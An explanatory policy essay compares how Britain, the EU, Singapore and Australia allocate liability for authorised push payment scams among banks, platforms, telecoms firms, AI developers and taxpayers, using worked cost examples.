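British banks argue that they are paying for other industries' failures. UK Finance says 66% of authorised push payment (APP) cases start online and 17% through telecoms, while banks are the only sector that has to reimburse victims. It wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute financially.

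Online cases account for 32% of the money lost and telecoms cases for 28%. The gap is much narrower than in the number of cases because many online cases are small purchase scams, while calls and texts often lead to expensive impersonation scams. If platforms and telecoms firms shared a bill according to the number of cases, platforms would pay almost four times as much as telecoms firms, compared with only about 14% more if they shared it according to losses.

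The figures depend on what victims say about how the scam began. UK Finance doesn't check individual cases, and many losses have no known origin.

Even perfect data on where frauds start wouldn't show who could have prevented the losses. If involvement in a fraud were enough to make a firm responsible, banks and other payment firms would be responsible for all APP fraud, since every case passes through them. Frauds that start online also differ in how much the platform can check. A platform that sells an advert can check the advertiser's identity before anyone sees it. The platform knows much less about a private seller listing one bicycle, and it may be unable to read encrypted messages.

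Platforms can fairly say that they see the advert but not the payment, and a dishonest seller's listing may look just like an honest one. The bank receiving the money can see, for example, that the account opened last week and has already taken payments from twenty strangers. Strict liability could also lead platforms to remove honest small businesses, because they have less evidence of who they are.

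But platforms could catch more fraud with better information. When UK Finance and a major platform tested sharing intelligence to screen adverts, detection of fraudulent ones rose by 30%. If the platform had been catching 50 out of every 100 fraudulent adverts, it would now catch 65. UK Finance doesn't report the starting rate or how many legitimate adverts were removed. The trial supports the banks' claim that platforms can prevent more fraud, but it also shows that platforms need the banks' help to do so.

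Regulators doubt platforms' voluntary efforts. In December 2026, the European Commission accused Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, according to PYMNTS's *EU Wants Meta to Beef Up Anti-Scam Protections* (2026).

Telecoms firms have a stronger case against paying for fraud when the scam is in what the caller says, because they shouldn't be listening to private calls. Their case is weaker when a criminal makes a call appear to come from a bank's number, since the deception then involves the network itself. Telecoms firms can also help without listening to calls, as British mobile networks already do by sending banks real-time signals that can help reveal a scam in progress.

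Banks are also partly responsible, because criminals need accounts to receive the money and banks decide who gets one. If technology firms covered all losses from scams that start online, banks would have less reason to close criminals' accounts.

### The EU's Payment Services Regulation

The new EU regulation makes banks refund consumers when a criminal poses as their own bank by using, for example, its phone number, its email address or a copy of its website. The customer must promptly report the fraud to the bank and the police. The bank can refuse only if it proves that the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

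The refund rule doesn't cover someone who pays a caller posing as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser, as The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) points out. According to the recitals, which explain the legislation's purpose, refunding every fraudulent payment would be disproportionate and very costly, and might make customers less vigilant, though they include no estimate of how much. Moral hazard doesn't explain this limit well, because a parent who hears a child's cloned voice isn't taking a risk in the hope of a refund any more than the victim of a fake bank call is. The better justification is that a bank can protect its own phone number and website but not the voice of a customer's child.

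Banks may still have to pay for other scams. If a bank has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud and doesn't suspend the payment, an honest customer bears none of the loss. An unusual payment isn't enough by itself to justify suspicion. The rule gives some victims of investment scams a way to get a refund, but it also gives banks a reason to suspend more legitimate payments.

The regulation then lets banks pass some losses on to platforms. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says that a platform that was told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will be liable to banks that have refunded customers. The agreed text applies this only to refunds for unauthorised payments and bank impersonation. If a customer willingly sends money because of a fake investment advert, and neither of those rules requires her bank to refund her, the platform owes nothing under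 this provision.

Liability also begins only once the platform knows about the content. Suppose three people each lose €1,000 to an advert for a fake bank website before anyone reports it, and ten more lose the same amount after the platform ignores a report. If the bank refunds all 13, it can claim €10,000 from the platform but not the first €3,000. A criminal who uses AI to replace each advert every few hours could steal most of the money before any report arrives. The rule therefore gives platforms a good reason to act on reports quickly but a weak one to look for fraud themselves.

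A separate duty deals with this weakness for financial adverts. Very large platforms and search engines must ask the advertiser for proof of authorisation and make their best efforts to check it before the advert appears. Automated checks against public registers should be cheap, and they target the investment scams that cost British victims the most. But they won't stop a criminal who copies a real firm's registration number unless the platform also checks that the advertiser works for that firm.

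Telecoms firms must take measures against impersonation, including faked caller numbers. If they don't, a bank that wants compensation has to rely on national law, because the regulation lets banks claim against platforms but not against telecoms firms.

None of these rules are in force yet. EU governments adopted the text by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A parliamentary committee approved it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December. The main rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably from late 2028.

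### Singapore and Australia

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since December 2024. It covers phishing in which a criminal imitates a legitimate organisation, gets the victim to enter her details on a fake website and uses them to take money without permission. The framework gives banks and telecoms firms specific duties. Banks must, for example, send alerts about outgoing payments and let customers freeze their accounts at any hour. Telecoms firms must block texts with known phishing links.

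Liability for the loss then follows a fixed order. Suppose a fake text costs a customer S$5,000. If the bank broke one of its duties, it pays the full S$5,000. If the bank complied but the telecoms firm did not, the telecoms firm pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss, although she can still complain through the usual channels.

This avoids arguments over percentages, and a short list of duties makes claims fairly cheap to decide. But the framework excludes platforms and scams in which victims send the money themselves. If AI mainly helps criminals persuade people to make payments, more losses will fall outside the rules. Singapore's total scam losses are also a poor measure of whether the framework works, because it covers only one kind of fraud.

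For other scams, Singapore relies more on government powers. In September 2026, parliament passed a law that lets police order banks and telecoms firms to share information and disable accounts linked to scams. Members worried that innocent people might lose access to their accounts, according to CNA's *Police get powers to order banks, telcos to share info* (2026). CNA's *MHA proposes giving police powers to order banks, telcos to share information* (2026) reported that the bill also included higher fines for designated online services that break the country's online crime law. Such fines can motivate platforms to act, but they don't compensate victims.

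Australia has the broadest of the three schemes. Its Scams Prevention Framework took effect on 1 July 2026 for banks, telecoms firms and digital platforms (Gupta, 2026, *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention*). These companies must prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams (Libatique, 2026, *Scams Prevention Framework applications open for AFCA membership*). Companies that fail risk large fines, and a victim can seek compensation from any that broke their duties. Several companies may have to share the cost of one scam.

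Suppose an Australian loses A$20,000 to a fake investment advert after both the platform and the bank missed clear warning signs. A complaints body could order each to pay the victim A$10,000. If both had taken reasonable steps, the victim would get nothing, however convincing the scam was. Independent Australia's opinion article *Australia lags behind on scam victim reimbursement* objects that the country still leaves many victims to pay for the failures of banks and regulators.

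Much will depend on how easily victims can show what went wrong inside a company, since they can't see how a platform screened an advert or what a bank's software noticed. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), which settles disputes outside court, is preparing to hear complaints under the framework from March 2027 (Martin, 2026, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*). In September it agreed with the telecoms ombudsman on how to handle them, which could affect how losses are divided between industries (Libatique, 2026, *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus*). Until AFCA has decided some cases, nobody will know how often victims get their money back or whether the threat of having to compensate them changes what companies do.

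The three schemes can give the same victim very different answers:

| Scam | EU, once the rules apply | Singapore | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief uses details entered on a fake bank website | Bank refunds, unless the customer was dishonest or grossly negligent | Bank or telecoms firm pays if it broke a listed duty | Companies that broke their duties pay |
| Caller using the bank's number persuades the customer to send money | Bank refunds, with the same exceptions | Not covered | Companies that broke their duties pay |
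| Customer sends money for an investment advertised on social media | Bank pays only if it failed in its own duties | Not covered | Companies that broke their duties pay |

The EU's rules are the most generous to people deceived by a scammer posing as a bank, and Australia's give victims of fake investments the best chance of getting compensation from a platform. Britain's rules, which have made banks refund many authorised scams since October 2024, cover more kinds of scam than the EU's or Australia's, but platforms and telecoms firms don't contribute to the refunds.

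### Could AI developers be made to pay?

A single AI company could, in principle, stop its model from helping thousands of criminals. Safeguards are possible, since two of the ten models in Squire's furniture test usually refused or made the scam harmless. The company also earns money from criminals who pay for its service.

Developers can reply that a language model is a general tool, like a phone, and that an honest seller may also ask for a delivery fee in advance. Developers usually can't see whether the goods arrive. A criminal can also switch to another model if one refuses to help.

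A safeguard can be worth its cost even if most of the criminals it turns away switch to another AI model. Suppose it costs a developer 10p per attempted £50 ticket scam, and 95% of those criminals switch. It still prevents 5% of the scams, saving an average of £2.50 for each 10p spent. If every major provider had to use the safeguard and only 60% of criminals could switch, each 10p would save £20. But making one developer pay the full £50 would charge it mostly for losses it couldn't have prevented, so a duty to take reasonable precautions fits better than automatic liability.

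Existing law makes it difficult for fraud victims to recover their losses from AI developers. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, but it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not money that a victim sends to a fraudster. Victims would also have to prove which model the criminal used, and many wouldn't know that AI was involved.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make fraud harder for developers to prevent. A criminal can remove the safeguards from a copy and run it on a private computer, where the developer can neither see the conversation nor cut off access. The developer can test a model before release and decide not to publish it, but that also denies it to honest users, including small companies building their own fraud detection. If the developer withdrew a model after release, people could still use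 the copies they had already downloaded.

It makes more sense to pursue people who sell altered models for fraud, because they know what their customers want. A company that rents out computers to run the models is an intermediate case, because it can respond to reports of abuse, much as a platform can remove a reported advert, but may not know what its customers are doing.

National liability rules also reach only some developers. If a gang in Southeast Asia uses an American model to defraud someone in Britain, a British court can probably enforce a judgment against the model's developer if it has offices or customers there. The court would struggle to enforce one against a foreign developer that gives its model away and does no business in Britain. Strict rules could therefore raise costs for the companies that courts can reach, while criminals switch to other developers' models.

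The law could instead require developers to mark what their models produce. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. These marks would probably help insurers more than people who answer phone calls, because an insurer receives a file it can check automatically. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are fake and 35 of the fakes carry a mark. Once the insurer removes those 35, fakes fall from 5% of claims to 1.6%, and a £20 video inspection of each £400 claim is no longer worthwhile.

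That benefit lasts only while forgers use tools that add marks. People running open-weight models can often switch the marking off, and unmarked fakes could become more convincing if employees assume that a picture without a mark is real. A duty to mark content is still worth having because it costs little.

### What should taxpayers fund?

Arresting a gang protects the customers of every bank, including banks that contributed nothing to the policing. Suppose a police unit costs £10 million a year and prevents £40 million of losses, spread evenly over 20 banks. Each bank saves £2 million, so none would pay for the unit alone, although together they would gain £30 million after paying for it. Governments usually fund services like this from taxes.

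In Britain, banks already jointly fund the Dedicated Card and Payment Crime Unit, whose officers come from two police forces. UK Finance says the unit prevented £273 million of fraud in 2025, up from £64.9 million in 2024, though a few big cases may explain the increase. The unit shows that an industry can pay for policing, but police paid by banks may concentrate on the frauds that cost banks the most. Victims of investment scams, who get back less of their money, might prefer different priorities.

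Shared detection systems have a similar public benefit, because one bank may see the payment while another sees the suspicious account. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, will start a study in early 2027 for an AI system that detects scams across banks, according to *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026).

The main objection to using taxes is that they can relieve companies of the cost of fraud they could have prevented. If the government refunded victims, a platform could keep the revenue from fraudulent adverts and a bank could spend less on fraud checks. Taxes are better suited to funding policing, courts and shared records than refunds. Public money could also help people who can't afford an expert to examine disputed evidence, when no bank or platform has a reason to pay for one.

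### Facts and fairness

Better data would narrow some disagreements about who should pay. Banks and platforms could measure what it costs each of them to prevent £1 of loss, including the harm to honest users. Regulators could compare how careful people are before and after refund rules change. AFCA's decisions may show whether a complaints body can divide responsibility without spending more than the dispute is worth. If platforms prevent few scams at great expense, the efficiency argument for making them liable would be much weaker.

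Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same numbers. Suppose a platform earns £200 from a scam advert that no reasonable check could have caught. Making the platform liable would not prevent the fraud, so the least-cost avoider principle gives no reason to make it pay. Many people would still think it shouldn't keep the £200. A rule that made platforms hand over such income would meet that objection without making them cover the whole loss.

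People also disagree about how much careful customers should pay towards the losses of careless ones. If a wealthy investor loses £80,000 chasing an implausible return and the bank refunds the money, a low-paid customer may help cover the refund through a monthly charge. Funding refunds through taxes would probably spread the burden more evenly between rich and poor, but people who never use the services that criminals exploit would also have to pay. If platforms paid the refunds, honest advertisers and their customers would bear part of the cost.

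The case for liability is strongest where it would both prevent fraud and be fair. A platform that sells an advert for a financial product knows who is paying, can check a public register before the advert appears and profits from the sale. A rule making the platform liable for losses when it skips that check would be cheap to comply with. The EU's regulation comes close to this. It requires the check but doesn't give the victim a refund when the platform fails to make it.
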